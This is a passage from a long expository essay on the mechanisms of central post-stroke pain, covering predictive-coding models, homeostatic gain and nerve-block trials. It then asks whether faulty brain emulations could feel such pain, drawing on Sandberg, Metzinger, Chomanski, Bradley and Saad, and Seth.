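If the expected pain and the signal are both zero, the brain's estimate of pain is zero however unreliable the signal is. The view therefore works only if the brain already expects pain, and its proponents have to explain why the brain would expect pain in an unharmed hand.

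This view also has to explain why the expectation lasts. Suppose each estimate becomes the next expectation, and the variances stay at 1 for the expectation and 9 for the signal. With a signal of zero, pain falls by a tenth at each step, from 4.5 to about 4.1 and then 3.6. After 20 steps it is about 0.6. *Dynamic expectation strength and precision shape human pain perception* describes experiments in which people continually adjusted their expectations to recent events. Central pain can last for decades, so something would have to keep renewing the expectation.

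Ramne and Sensinger try to explain this with a model that learns from past pain. The model predicts the next level of pain by multiplying its last estimate by a number, A, and adding the effect of any cues. The predicted pain fades if A is below 1 and grows if A is above 1. A second calculation adjusts A whenever the pain differs from the prediction. In the example above, an A of about 1.11 would be enough to stop the pain from fading.

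They simulated three histories before a nerve injury. In one, pain faded slowly after each harmful event, so the model learned an A close to 1 and had a high risk of spontaneous pain after the injury. In another, pain faded quickly, and the risk was lower. The third had no painful events, so the model never learned that pain fades. A therefore stayed close to 1, and the risk was again higher.

The result for slowly fading pain agrees with a finding Ramne and Sensinger call well established, that persistent pain before a loss of nerve supply makes neuropathic pain more likely afterwards. They acknowledge that the result for a life without pain still needs evidence. That result would also apply to very few stroke patients, since almost everyone has had a burn or bruise that stopped hurting.

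The severity of the damage also mattered. When the signal's variance was 0.64, pain stayed close to zero. At 64, it settled at a steady, intermediate level whatever the starting value of A. At 640,000, the signal had almost no influence and the outcome depended on A at the time of the injury. Pain tended to stay high if A was 1.1 and to disappear if A was 0.9. If A was about 1, pain varied widely. Ramne and Sensinger therefore suggest that partial damage should tend to cause monotonous pain, while complete damage should cause attacks, constant severe pain or no pain at all. When they published this prediction, nobody had compared it with clinical findings.

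These simulations represent a general injury, not a stroke, and the researchers set several of the model's values by hand. The model represents harm to the body as a single number, so it cannot explain why central pain burns or why cold sets it off. It also leaves out the affective component of pain.

### The Embodied Predictive Interoception Coding model

The formula does not specify where in the brain the weighing happens. Barrett and Simmons (2015) proposed an answer for interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, in their Embodied Predictive Interoception Coding (EPIC) model. It works as follows:

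1. Areas that regulate the heart, hormones and immune system, including parts of the cingulate cortex and anterior insula, send commands to the body.
2. The same areas send the middle and posterior insula a prediction of the sensations that should follow.
3. Signals from the body reach the middle and posterior insula, mostly through the thalamus.
4. Neurons there compute the difference between the prediction and the signals, called the prediction error, and send it back.
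5. The regulating areas can then revise the prediction, change the state of the body to match it, or change how much weight the incoming signals receive.

This division of labour follows from the structure of the cortex. The posterior insula has a well-developed layer IV, which amplifies input from the thalamus and spreads it to other layers. The areas that make the predictions lack a fully developed layer IV, so Barrett and Simmons expect them to respond weakly to prediction errors and change their predictions slowly. They cite a study in which rising blood glucose reduced the response to pictures of food in the middle insula but not in the anterior insula. This fits the model, but the evidence is indirect and concerns hunger, not pain.

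If predictions change slowly, an expectation of pain could last much longer than in the worked example. The model still does not explain how a stroke patient would come to expect pain. The illness Barrett and Simmons discuss in detail is depression.

### Applying the model to stroke

Lemos and colleagues apply the EPIC model to central post-stroke pain. A stroke in the thalamus, or in the white matter between the thalamus and cortex, cuts off the posterior insula's input. The insula can no longer compare predictions properly with signals from the body, so its prediction errors become unreliable. The system that adjusts the weight of incoming signals then loses its precision and becomes overactive. This raises gain too far, causing spontaneous pain, allodynia and hyperalgesia.

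This account conflicts with the formula, which gives unreliable signals less weight. The two could agree if the brain overestimates how reliable the signals are. Suppose a lesion distorts a harmless signal so that it arrives as 8, with a true variance of 9. If the brain still treats the variance as 1, the estimate is 6.5 instead of 5.3. Lemos and colleagues mention distorted signals but give no calculation, so it is unclear whether they mean this error.

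There is little direct evidence that the insula becomes overactive in this way. Lemos and colleagues support the claim with a study of acute pain, a general review of pain imaging from 2000 and a study of primate anatomy. A scan of one patient with central pain after a parietal stroke is more relevant. It showed increased activity in the insula and somatosensory cortex during allodynia, but sensitized neurons responding to touch could produce the same result.

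Lemos and colleagues also describe a study in which 23 stroke patients with pain had less grey matter in the insula and in somatosensory, prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex than 22 without pain. In monkeys, a lesion in the thalamus also reduced grey matter in the anterior and posterior insula. A lesion can therefore affect areas in the EPIC model, but reduced grey matter does not show that those areas are making faulty predictions.

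Strokes that damage the posterior insula itself are harder for this view to explain. Lemos and colleagues report that imaging studies often find such strokes in patients with central pain. If the posterior insula is where the brain compares predictions with signals, these strokes may destroy the neurons whose gain is supposed to rise. Supporters would need to argue that the excessive gain occurs in surviving tissue, or that uncorrected predictions alone can cause the pain.

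In an earlier version of the model, *Thalamic Bursts and the Epic Pain Model*, Saab and Barrett (2017) proposed that random or excessive signals from an injured nerve make accurate predictions impossible. The model can therefore explain pain by too much input after a nerve injury and by too little after a stroke. Both explanations may be true, but a model that allows both is hard to refute until someone specifies how much prediction error should cause how much pain.

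Saab and Barrett also suggested that thalamic bursts carry an error signal that helps the brain cope with pain. LeBlanc and colleagues, from Saab's laboratory, later found that triggering bursts reduced allodynia, as this idea predicts. But Saab and Barrett acknowledged a contradiction. Bursts depend mainly on inhibition from the thalamic reticular nucleus, and studies of people with chronic pain suggest that this nucleus is less active than normal.

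### Circuits that raise their own gain

Circuits that lose input can also become more excitable without any expectation of pain. Neurons tend to keep their activity within a normal range, a process called homeostatic plasticity. *Homeostatic activity regulation as a mechanism underlying the effect of brain stimulation* explains that a cortical network that loses input can strengthen its excitatory connections, weaken its inhibitory ones or make its neurons easier to excite.

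Xiong, Ping and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing excitatory activity of somatosensory cortex alleviates neuropathic pain*, tested whether this happens in mice after a temporary loss of blood flow to the spinal cord. They imaged neurons in the hind-leg area of the somatosensory cortex. Six hours after the injury, activity had dropped sharply. It returned to normal within a day, and by 48 hours a larger proportion of neurons was active than before the injury.

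The researchers also recorded from neurons in slices of this cortex. In mice given a sham operation, the neurons fired 1.72 times per second. After the injury, the rate was 0.26 at six hours, 1.72 at three days and 5.13 at two weeks. The cortex had therefore more than compensated, since its neurons ended up firing three times as fast as normal. However, a slice is cut off from the rest of the brain, so these rates show how excitable the tissue had become, not how active it was in the living animal.

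Suppose a cortical neuron has a gain of 1 and normally receives 8 units of input from the hand and 2 from elsewhere in the brain, so its output is 10. If a stroke removes the input from the hand, its output falls to 2. The neuron can restore its usual output by raising its gain to 5, but that output is now driven entirely by input from elsewhere in the brain. If the neuron overshoots to three times its usual output, as the neurons in the slices did, its output is 30. Other areas might then respond as if the hand were sending a strong signal.

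If lost activity causes the overshoot, stimulating the cortex should prevent it. Xiong and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the somatosensory cortex for two three-hour sessions a day, starting on the second day after the injury. The treated mice tolerated more pressure on their paws than untreated mice, and their cortex did not develop the exaggerated response to stimulation. Blocking inhibition in the cortex also reduced the animals' hypersensitivity, but it should have increased it if lost inhibition there were the cause. The stimulation may also have activated pathways from the brain that suppress pain signals in the spinal cord.

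*Central Gain Control in Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* describes a similar theory about hearing, in which neurons in the auditory system become overactive as they compensate for damage to the ear. This could explain why people hear sounds that are not there. *Sensory overamplification in layer 5 auditory corticofugal projection neurons* questions whether "homeostatic" is the right word, because a homeostatic process should bring activity back to its starting level. The same doubt applies to the mice, because a process that only restored normal activity would not explain their hypersensitivity.

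A circuit that loses input can compensate by becoming more excitable, but its connections can also weaken because they are little used. *Reconciling Homeostatic and Use-Dependent Plasticity in the Context of Somatosensory Deprivation* argues that both processes probably shape somatosensory cortex after it loses its input. A theory of central pain would need to explain why compensation outweighs weakening in some patients but not in others.

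### Few tests in patients

Few studies have tested these ideas in people with central pain. Lemos and colleagues describe one that used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while patients with central post-stroke pain anticipated a painful stimulus. Anticipation activated parietal and frontal cortex in the undamaged hemisphere. The researchers suggested that the damaged hemisphere had reduced its response to adapt to constant pain signals. The study examined the expectation of new pain, so it does not show whether an expectation maintains the patients' existing pain.

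A larger study by De Ridder and colleagues recorded the resting brain waves of 50 people with pain, 50 with tinnitus and 50 healthy people. Both patient groups had more theta activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers attributed both conditions to the brain updating its beliefs when input is missing, but resting activity cannot show what a brain is predicting.

Most of the other evidence comes from healthy volunteers. In *Investigating the Influence of Experimentally Induced Secondary Hyperalgesia*, researchers made an area of skin unusually sensitive and then manipulated how much pain people expected. The gap between expected and felt pain shrank towards zero on normal skin but persisted on the sensitized skin. This result came from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that sensitization could prevent expectations from becoming accurate. If so, the two accounts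 could describe parts of the same process.

Researchers could test the account in patients by repeating Jepma's experiment on both sides of the body. If the damaged side sends less reliable signals, the cues should change the pain more there than on the healthy side.

### How the predictions differ

Craig's disinhibition theory and the sensitization account both predict that numbing the painful area can stop the pain. If the brain infers pain because signals are missing, numbing the area could leave the pain unchanged or make it worse. In the formula, the estimate moves towards the expected 5 when a numb hand sends no usable information. But Haroutounian's nerve blocks stopped the pain in nearly every patient.

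Supporters could reply that the brain treats the lack of signals from a numbed nerve as reliable evidence that nothing is wrong, which would move its estimate of pain towards zero. They would then have to explain why the brain does not treat the loss of signals after a stroke the same way. If the stroke makes the pathway noisy instead of silent, an anaesthetic in the arm would not repair the pathway.

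The account fits better with the effects of treatments that restore sensation. Ramne and Sensinger predict that reliable signals from an unharmed body should reduce the pain. The man Pickering and colleagues treated with deep brain stimulation fits this prediction, because his sensation improved as his pain fell.

The versions of the account also differ in timing. Under the formula, pain should increase as soon as the signals become unreliable. Compensatory gain takes days or weeks to develop, which better fits the gradual onset that Lemos and colleagues describe.

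This view also suggests that an accurate emulation could be in pain because it has no simulated body, but the theory has little direct support in patients. The risk would depend on what the modellers copy. An emulation with fixed connection strengths could not develop compensatory gain while it runs, but it might still contain an expectation of pain copied from the original brain.

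## What follows for a faulty brain emulation: the case for concern and the cases against

Damage to the nervous system can cause severe pain in a healthy limb, and an emulation could contain similar damage by mistake. The argument for worrying about this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Severe pain does not need injured tissue. A defect in the brain or spinal cord can be enough.
2. An emulation reproduces the organization on which pain depends, so it can feel pain if the original brain could.
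3. Errors in an emulation can match the defects that cause pain in patients.
4. A faulty emulation could therefore be in severe pain, with nothing in its simulated body to show it.

Strokes and spinal cord injuries provide good evidence for the first premise but none for the second, because every known case of central pain has occurred in a living brain. The third premise is a prediction about software that nobody has built. Even if all three are true, they show only that such pain is possible.

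Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, and Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, define an emulation as a software model so faithful to a scanned brain that its internal causal structure is essentially the same. The second premise is true if feelings depend only on that structure. Most people who accept it hold some form of functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Sandberg accepts that functionalism may be false and regards emulation partly as a way to test it.

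Suppose modellers scan a woman with thalamic pain in her left hand and copy her brain perfectly. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that an exact emulation of a disordered brain would have the same disorder. They were writing about mental illness, but the reasoning applies equally to pain. If the second premise is true, the copy feels her hand burning. Now suppose modellers scan a healthy brain, but software errors leave the emulation in the same state as the first. The two emulations would work in the same way, so both should feel pain, even though a blocked artery caused one defect and a programming error caused the other.

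Accidental errors in an emulation are unlikely to match the changes that cause central pain, because they would have to reproduce the whole altered circuit, including whatever changed in the months after the stroke. The rest of the emulation would also have to work well enough to feel anything. A crude early emulation may contain the right defect but have no mind that could feel the pain, in which case the danger is greatest in emulations that are nearly accurate.

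### The case for concern

In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warned that flaws in early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to care for. MercatorNet quotes his argument that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Modellers could end up with many emulated patients. Sandberg was unsure whether they could instead store a damaged emulation and try to make a better version.

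Because there may be no easy way to prove that software can suffer, he proposes a "principle of assuming the most". As quoted by BioEdge, it says modellers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. The rule needs a slight change for a faulty emulation, since the original person may never have been in pain. Modellers would have to assume that the emulation could feel what a person with the same defect feels. The principle is a guide to acting under uncertainty and adds no evidence that emulations feel anything.

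On his blog, aleph.se, Sandberg explains why modellers might be slow to adopt such a rule. People who build a simulation easily believe they know everything about it, although they have to run it to find out what it does. It is also convenient for a research group to decide that its simulations do not matter morally, and painful to change that decision later.

Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. Either could work for the pain of an emulated burn, but central pain is harder to stop. A virtual drug that silenced the simulated nociceptors would not affect activity that starts in the thalamus, and real drugs relieve central pain only slightly on average. Modellers could restore a missing connection or reset a threshold, which doctors cannot do, but only if they have found the fault.

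Leaving out the pain system could even cause pain. A thalamus loses the same input whether a programmer deletes the spinothalamic tract or an injury cuts it. In the worked example of disinhibition, deleting the cold channel raised the output of the pain channel from 0 to 10. Removing every region involved in feeling pain would avoid this, but researchers disagree about which regions those are. This objection is inferred from patients, and nobody has tested it in a model.

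Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, object to a similar measure for a different reason. They imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Developing her with a disabled pain centre might make her less likely to suffer, but they think it would probably impair her ability to function, which would be bad for her and make her less useful.

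Emma begins as an average of many brains, and at first her processing is barely coherent. Her makers change her connections and settings by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and it takes another million or so before she thinks coherently. Bradley and Saad use the story to illustrate wrongs that a project could easily commit while trying to make an emulation safe, and they stress that it is not a forecast. Emma's makers cause much of her suffering deliberately. For example, they repeatedly induce stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having unwanted thoughts. Bradley and Saad also count her confusion and mental impairment as suffering.

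Her makers could monitor her for brain states that accompany pain in humans. Bradley and Saad reply that many of her states would be so far outside the human range that neuroscientists might be unable to interpret them. The company would also have a stronger incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent the suffering itself. Their point about unfamiliar states applies less to a nearly accurate emulation with one fault in its thalamus, because researchers could compare its activity with recordings from patients.

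Some defects would be deliberate. Bradley and Saad mention researchers who used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked that virtual interventions, unlike interventions on people, have no limits. Pain researchers might one day emulate a rat with a damaged spinothalamic tract in order to test drugs. The third premise would then be true by design, and a better model of central pain would give stronger reason for concern.

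Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk without better theories of consciousness and suffering. He also sets out four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
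- It can have states with negative value, which it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real and cannot distance itself from them, a property he calls transparency.

Metzinger holds that a system that fails any of these conditions cannot suffer, but he does not claim that they are sufficient. Central pain illustrates transparency, since a patient may know that her hand is unharmed and the burning feels no less real. Someone with pain asymbolia would not meet the condition about negative value, at least for the pain that no longer bothers them.

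These conditions also help identify which faulty emulations could suffer. According to Metzinger, a conscious system without a coherent self-model cannot suffer. Emma in her earliest state would probably lack one, although Bradley and Saad do not rule out that she suffers before she can think coherently. Patients with thalamic pain can describe the pain as their own, so an emulation with a similar local fault might meet all four conditions. Metzinger would still be cautious about a badly scrambled emulation, because he thinks that even a rudimentary self-model gives a system moral standing.

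Chomanski reviews the worry that engineering errors could create suffering that researchers fail to notice and therefore cannot stop. He then asks what else could be wrong with creating emulations if modellers solved this problem. His main concern is their vulnerability. He adapts a definition by Nicholas Vrousalis, under which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. An emulation with central pain would fit this definition closely, because only people with access to its code could repair it.

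Chomanski compares emulations to very small children, except that emulations might be dependent for their whole lives. He concludes that it would be permissible to create a vulnerable being in an imagined world where everybody reliably acts justly. In the real world, he argues, the answer depends on institutions that prevent abuse, and he prefers competing institutions to a single central one. But hidden pain would be a problem even in his just world, because people cannot repair a fault they do not know about.

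Sandberg, Metzinger, Chomanski, and Bradley and Saad write about suffering or brain damage in general. None of them bases their argument on central pain, so applying their arguments to it here is an inference from the clinical evidence.

### Whether most errors would cause pain

A critic can accept that emulations have feelings and still doubt the third premise. Only about one stroke patient in ten develops central pain, and it often begins weeks or months after the stroke. It seems to require damage to a particular pathway, surviving neurons that can produce the pain, and usually time for those neurons to change. Most errors in an emulation would not meet these conditions. An error in the visual cortex would probably distort sight, and large errors throughout the brain might prevent the emulation from working.

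The pattern of errors matters as much as their size. In the disinhibition example, the pain channel receives 20 units of drive, loses 15 to inhibition and responds only above a threshold of 10. If a calibration error halves every connection, the channel receives 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 units and stays silent. If the error weakens only the inhibition, the channel responds once inhibition falls by more than a third. Random errors might largely cancel out, but a modeller who underestimates one type of inhibitory synapse would repeat the mistake wherever that type occurs.

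An emulation might have the pain from the start. In patients, the pain may not begin until surviving neurons become more excitable, but an emulation's neurons could be too excitable when it is first run.

Even a rare defect could occur in a project that tries many versions, as Emma's makers do. If one version in 1,000 has a defect that causes pain, a project that runs 5,000 independent versions has a more than 99% chance of creating at least one that is in pain. These figures are invented, and real versions would resemble one another, so a project might repeat the same harmless errors or the same harmful one. The narrower doubt is a good reason to think that any particular faulty emulation is probably not in central pain, but a weaker reason to think that a large project would never create one that is.

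### Whether a computation can feel anything

Other critics reject the second premise. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In MindBlog's (2026) summary of his reasons, a simulated brain may not produce experience, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make the computer wet and a simulated gut does not digest food. Seth also thinks that basic feelings such as mood and hunger come from the brain's perception of the body from within, which helps to keep the organism alive, and a silicon chip has no life to preserve. If he is right, even a perfect emulation of the brain of a patient with thalamic pain would feel nothing.

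In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues against assuming that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Digital computers can only approximate some of the processes in a brain, such as continuously varying electromagnetic fields. Nitric oxide, a signalling molecule, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of points. Some spikes also appear to protect the neuron that fires them from harmful by-products of its metabolism, which makes its signals hard to separate from the processes that keep it alive.

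Functionalists could reply that modellers should simulate these processes too. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, similarly says that a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism. More detail would answer the complaint that an emulation leaves out something important, but not the comparison with rain, which applies however detailed the simulation is.

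The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar denial for a different reason. In this theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that an ordinary digital computer has very little of this integration, whatever program it runs, so an emulation on such a machine would have little or no feeling. Krzanowski and Krzanowski list Tononi's work among the views of the mind that do not fit the assumptions behind emulation.

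Tononi's theory does not require life, though, so hardware whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do could in principle be conscious. If the theory is right, the same faulty emulation could feel no pain on an ordinary computer but be in pain on hardware of this kind.

Functionalists answer the comparison with rain by pointing out that some simulations do the real thing. A simulated calculator really adds numbers. If pain is more like adding than like getting wet, simulated pain could be real pain.

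The best-known functionalist argument imagines a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Replacing a single neuron seems unlikely to end consciousness, and it seems strange that experience could fade while the person went on describing it as before. A patient with central pain, for example, would complain of a burning hand throughout the operation. Functionalists conclude that the person would probably still be conscious with an entirely silicon brain.

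Seth reports two objections. Ned Block argues that the thought experiment assumes what it is supposed to prove. If consciousness depends on living neurons, replacing them would change the person's experience, perhaps without the person noticing. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that silicon parts could not match neurons exactly, so the person's behaviour would probably change too. The thought experiment supports a silicon brain more directly than an emulation, and if Tononi is right, the difference between the two matters a great deal. The surgeon installs physical parts that send signals to one another, while an emulation is a program on a general-purpose computer.

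Neither side has a decisive argument. Seth says his objections make computational functionalism less plausible but do not disprove it. He also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. An emulation would copy a brain's organization more closely than any other program, but it would not be alive, so it is unclear how much more plausible its consciousness would be on his view.

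Sandberg told Live Science that we may need a human emulation, which we could ask whether it was in pain, to get philosophically relevant information. Its answer would be weak evidence, because an accurate copy of a patient who complains of a burning hand would make the same complaint whether or not it felt anything. Someone who thinks functionalism has a 20% chance of being true has reason to cut an estimate of the risk to a fifth, but not to zero, so Sandberg's principle can apply while the debate is unresolved.

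### Emulations without a body or a way to report pain

Writers on emulation differ about whether an emulated brain needs a body. Gizmodo says it will need an emulated body in a simulated environment. Krzanowski and Krzanowski say one of the standard assumptions is that an emulation does not have to be fully embodied. Modellers may also want to test some brain regions before building the rest.

An emulation without a body might also have no way to report pain. Discover describes a similar worry that Greely raised about organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. An animal can show distress through its body, but an organoid or an isolated brain mostly cannot.

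If the damaged circuit produces central pain by itself, removing the body might not protect an emulation. Craig's theory is a partial exception, because signals from the body may supply the drive that disinhibition needs. On other theories, the lack of a body could trigger the pain if the emulation is detailed enough. A model whose neurons have no calcium channels, for example, could not reproduce the mechanism that makes thalamic neurons burst when they lose their input. Modellers could look for abnormal firing in an emulation that could not report pain, but bursts also occur in patients without pain.

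If this kind of pain comes from sensitized neurons responding abnormally to ordinary signals, an emulation with no input would usually be free of it. The danger would come from modellers trying to replace the missing signals. In the earlier example, a weak, steady background had no effect on a healthy neuron but made a sensitized one respond. Modellers who supplied such a background might think it harmless, and would notice the problem only if they compared the neuron's output with a healthy neuron's.

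If the brain infers pain when signals go missing, the type of replacement signal matters more than its strength. Suppose an emulation has copied an expectation of pain from the original brain. If the modellers replace the missing signals with noise that averages zero, the estimate of pain stays close to that expectation. If they use a constant zero, and the emulated brain treats it as reliable, the estimate falls almost to zero. The expectation would also fade unless something renewed it. But while it lasted, an emulation that couldn't report its pain could pass every check of its wiring and settings, because the copy would be accurate.

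## Does central pain need signals from the body?

The accounts of central pain differ most clearly in what they predict when signals from the painful area stop. The pain should continue if the damaged brain generates it without those signals, but it should stop if sensitized neurons are responding abnormally to ordinary signals, or if those signals excite a pathway that has lost its inhibition.

Signals from the body may start the pain, as they do when a burn makes the surrounding skin tender. They may only sustain it, so that a stroke starts the pain and ordinary signals from a healthy hand keep it going. Or they may be unnecessary, because activity in the brain is enough. Each claim needs its own evidence. If numbing a patient's hand stops her pain, that is good evidence that signals from the hand sustain it. But those signals may not have started it, and another patient's brain might produce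 the same pain without them.

### Numbing the painful limb after a stroke

In *How central is central poststroke pain?*, Haroutounian, Ford and colleagues (2018) numbed the painful limbs of eight patients with central post-stroke pain. To be eligible, patients needed pain in an arm or leg that a nerve block could cover completely, according to the study's registration (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Peripheral Sensory Input in Central Post Stroke Pain (CPSP)*). The pain had to have lasted at least three months and averaged at least 4 out of 10 over the previous week.

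The researchers used ultrasound to find the nerves that serve the painful limb and injected 2% lidocaine around them. Lidocaine blocks the sodium channels that nerve fibres need to fire, so signals from the limb could no longer reach the spinal cord. Patients rated their pain before the injection and 30 minutes after. The researchers also tested patients' sensation of cold, warmth, pinprick and brushing.

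At 30 minutes, seven patients had no pain and the eighth patient's pain had fallen by more than half. The median pain rating fell from 6.5 to 0. According to the American Pain Society's *PAIN Summary* (2018), even the eighth patient was free of pain at some point during the half hour. A later review, *Development of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for central poststroke pain*, wrongly reports relief in 50% of patients. The 50% in the original abstract refers to the drop in the eighth patient's pain.

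The block also ended all the patients' hypersensitivity to touch and temperature. This is unsurprising, because brushing a hand cannot hurt if no signal leaves it, whatever the cause of the pain. The loss of spontaneous pain is much more informative. The block stopped this pain while removing still more input, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that thalamic neurons burst, and so cause pain, because they have lost input.

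Haroutounian and colleagues concluded that the brain was unlikely to be generating the pain on its own. That is reasonable, but the brain could still supply most of the drive. Suppose a neuron in the pain pathway responds only to input above 10 units, and its output is the excess. The damaged brain supplies 8 units and the hand supplies 4, so the output is 2 and the hand hurts. A nerve block removes the hand's 4 units, which leaves the input below the threshold and stops the pain, although two thirds of the drive came from the brain. If the brain supplied 12 units, the block would only reduce the output from 6 to 2, and some pain would remain.

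The block also stopped every type of signal at once, so the study cannot show which ones sustained the pain. Sensitized neurons may have been amplifying ordinary signals, but the American Pain Society's summary mentions another possibility, that damage to the brain or spinal cord makes the sensory nerves themselves overexcitable. In animals with spinal cord injuries, some nociceptors seem to grow new branches in the dorsal horn. If something similar happens after a stroke, the limb may be sending abnormal signals to neurons that respond to them normally.

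The signals probably came from the limb itself, because a block in the arm or leg does not stop activity that starts in the nerve cell bodies beside the spine, where phantom limb pain often seems to originate.

### Placebo responses and lidocaine in the blood

The study had no placebo group, and the patients knew they were receiving an anaesthetic. It also had only eight patients. Seven successes out of eight gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 47% to nearly 100%, so the true success rate might be only about half. PAINWeek's *Understanding Central Poststroke Pain* reports that Elon Eisenberg, who co-wrote an accompanying editorial, noted the small sample and the missing control group but still called the study "profoundly perceptive".

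A placebo response is unlikely to explain the nerve block's whole effect. The block ended central post-stroke pain in nearly every patient, while sham treatment reduced it by about a fifth or less in the trial of magnetic stimulation that Cox and colleagues describe. But an injection that makes a painful arm go numb may raise much stronger expectations of relief than a sham magnetic pulse.

The lidocaine may instead have worked somewhere other than the injection site. Some of it always passes into the blood, which carries it to the brain, and this is why the researchers measured its concentration in the blood. Lidocaine in the blood can relieve central pain. In *Intravenous lidocaine relieves spinal cord injury pain* (2005), Finnerup, Biering-Sørensen and colleagues gave 24 patients an infusion of 5 milligrams of lidocaine per kilogram of body weight and, on another occasion, a placebo. Neither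 the patients nor the researchers knew which was which. Lidocaine reduced spontaneous pain at and below the level of the injury.

Other trials of lidocaine have been less encouraging. SCIRE Project's *PN Table 26 Anaesthetic Medications for Post SCI Pain* (2023) summarises a Swedish trial by Kvarnström and colleagues, who gave ten patients half that dose and found no significant difference from a placebo. Pain fell by half in one patient on lidocaine and in five on ketamine. According to SCIRE Project's *Pain Following Spinal Cord Injury* (2024), mexiletine, an oral drug that works much like lidocaine, does not improve the abnormal, unpleasant sensations that follow these injuries.

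Even in the successful trial, the infusion relieved pain much less than the nerve block did. Pain fell by a third or more in only 11 of the 24 patients. The infusion also did not reduce pain from cold or the exaggerated response to pinprick. Lidocaine placed around a nerve normally enters the blood more slowly than infused lidocaine, so its peak blood concentration should be lower for the same dose.

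Intravenous lidocaine also did little for the patients with damaged peripheral nerves in the 2014 study that IASP describes, although nerve blocks relieved their pain. But those patients did not have central pain, and their brains may have responded differently. Researchers could test whether lidocaine relieves pain after a stroke by acting through the blood. They would inject the dose used in a nerve block around a nerve in a limb that does not hurt. If the explanation is right, this injection should also relieve the pain.

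### A controlled trial in France

MedPath's *The Role of Peripheral Afferents in Modulating Post-stroke Central Pain* describes APEDOC, a French trial that is testing the nerve block against a placebo. Inserm, the French national medical research institute, is running it at two hospitals near Paris. The researchers plan to randomly assign 36 patients to three equal groups, which receive lidocaine, the longer-acting anaesthetic levobupivacaine, or salt water. Each patient has two injections of the same substance, 14 days apart.

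Patients must have had a stroke at least six months earlier and have chronic pain of at least 4 out of 10 in an arm or leg. The main outcome is the change in pain from just before each injection to 45 minutes after it, when the researchers expect the greatest effect. They also measure pain at five hours, and patients then keep a diary for two weeks. If the relief lasts for days after the numbness wears off, the temporary loss of input must have changed something that normally keeps the pain going.

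The trial is double-blind, but many patients will probably guess whether they received anaesthetic or salt water, because only the anaesthetic numbs the arm. The researchers plan to check this with a questionnaire.

The salt water controls for patients' expectations but not for the effects of lidocaine in the blood. Each lidocaine injection contains 400 milligrams, a little more than the 350 milligrams a 70-kilogram person would have received in Finnerup's trial. The levobupivacaine group is a partial check, since it receives only 25 milligrams. But levobupivacaine is more potent, so the doses are not directly comparable.

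The registry entry in AI Analytics' *The Role of Peripheral Afferents in Modulating Post-stroke Central Pain*, updated in April 2026, listed the trial as recruiting, with an expected completion date of 8 September 2026. The researchers do not appear to have published results by early October.

Both studies are limited to patients whose pain a nerve block can cover. The French trial excludes people whose pain is too widespread, and the American study also excluded people taking anticoagulants, which many stroke patients need. So neither can show whether pain across half the body, including the face and trunk, depends on signals from the body in the same way.

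### After a spinal cord injury

Some people feel burning in their feet after a spinal cord injury that doctors classify as complete, although a few nerve fibres may have survived. Doctors can try to block these fibres with spinal anaesthesia, an injection of anaesthetic into the fluid around the spinal cord.

According to the SCIRE Project, lidocaine given through a catheter in the lower back briefly relieves neuropathic pain after spinal cord injury. The drug could work by blocking signals from the legs that would otherwise cross the injury through surviving fibres. But lidocaine also acts on the spinal cord itself, and it could reach damaged neurons at the edge of the injury through the spinal fluid. If the pain comes from abnormal firing in those neurons, it would depend on activity in the cord, even if no signals came from the legs.

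Pain that persists after spinal anaesthesia is also hard to interpret. If the drug numbs the body to a point above the injury and the pain remains, the source is probably in the brain or higher in the cord. But scar tissue can stop the drug from spreading past the injury, so it may fail without reaching the source.

In 1978 the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neurosurgeon John Loeser described paraplegic patients who still had severe pain in the lower body after surgeons had removed a segment of the spinal cord. No nerve fibre could carry a signal across the gap, so in these patients at least, the pain did not need signals travelling up the cord from the painful area.

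This does not show that the brain produced the pain alone. The cord above the gap was still connected to the brain, and its lowest neurons, having lost their usual input, might have been firing abnormally. The brain also still received signals from the skin of the upper body, and from the abdominal organs through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord. Sensitized neurons might respond to any of these signals. The same doubt applies to the rats whose thalamic neurons kept firing abnormally after researchers cut the cord above the injury, since the rest of the body was still sending signals.

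Finnerup and colleagues thought their lidocaine infusion had probably calmed overexcitable neurons in the brain or spinal cord. The drug worked about as well in the 12 patients without hypersensitive skin as in the 12 with it. This is consistent with a central source of the pain, but an infusion also reaches the peripheral nerves.

### Pain from stimulating the brain

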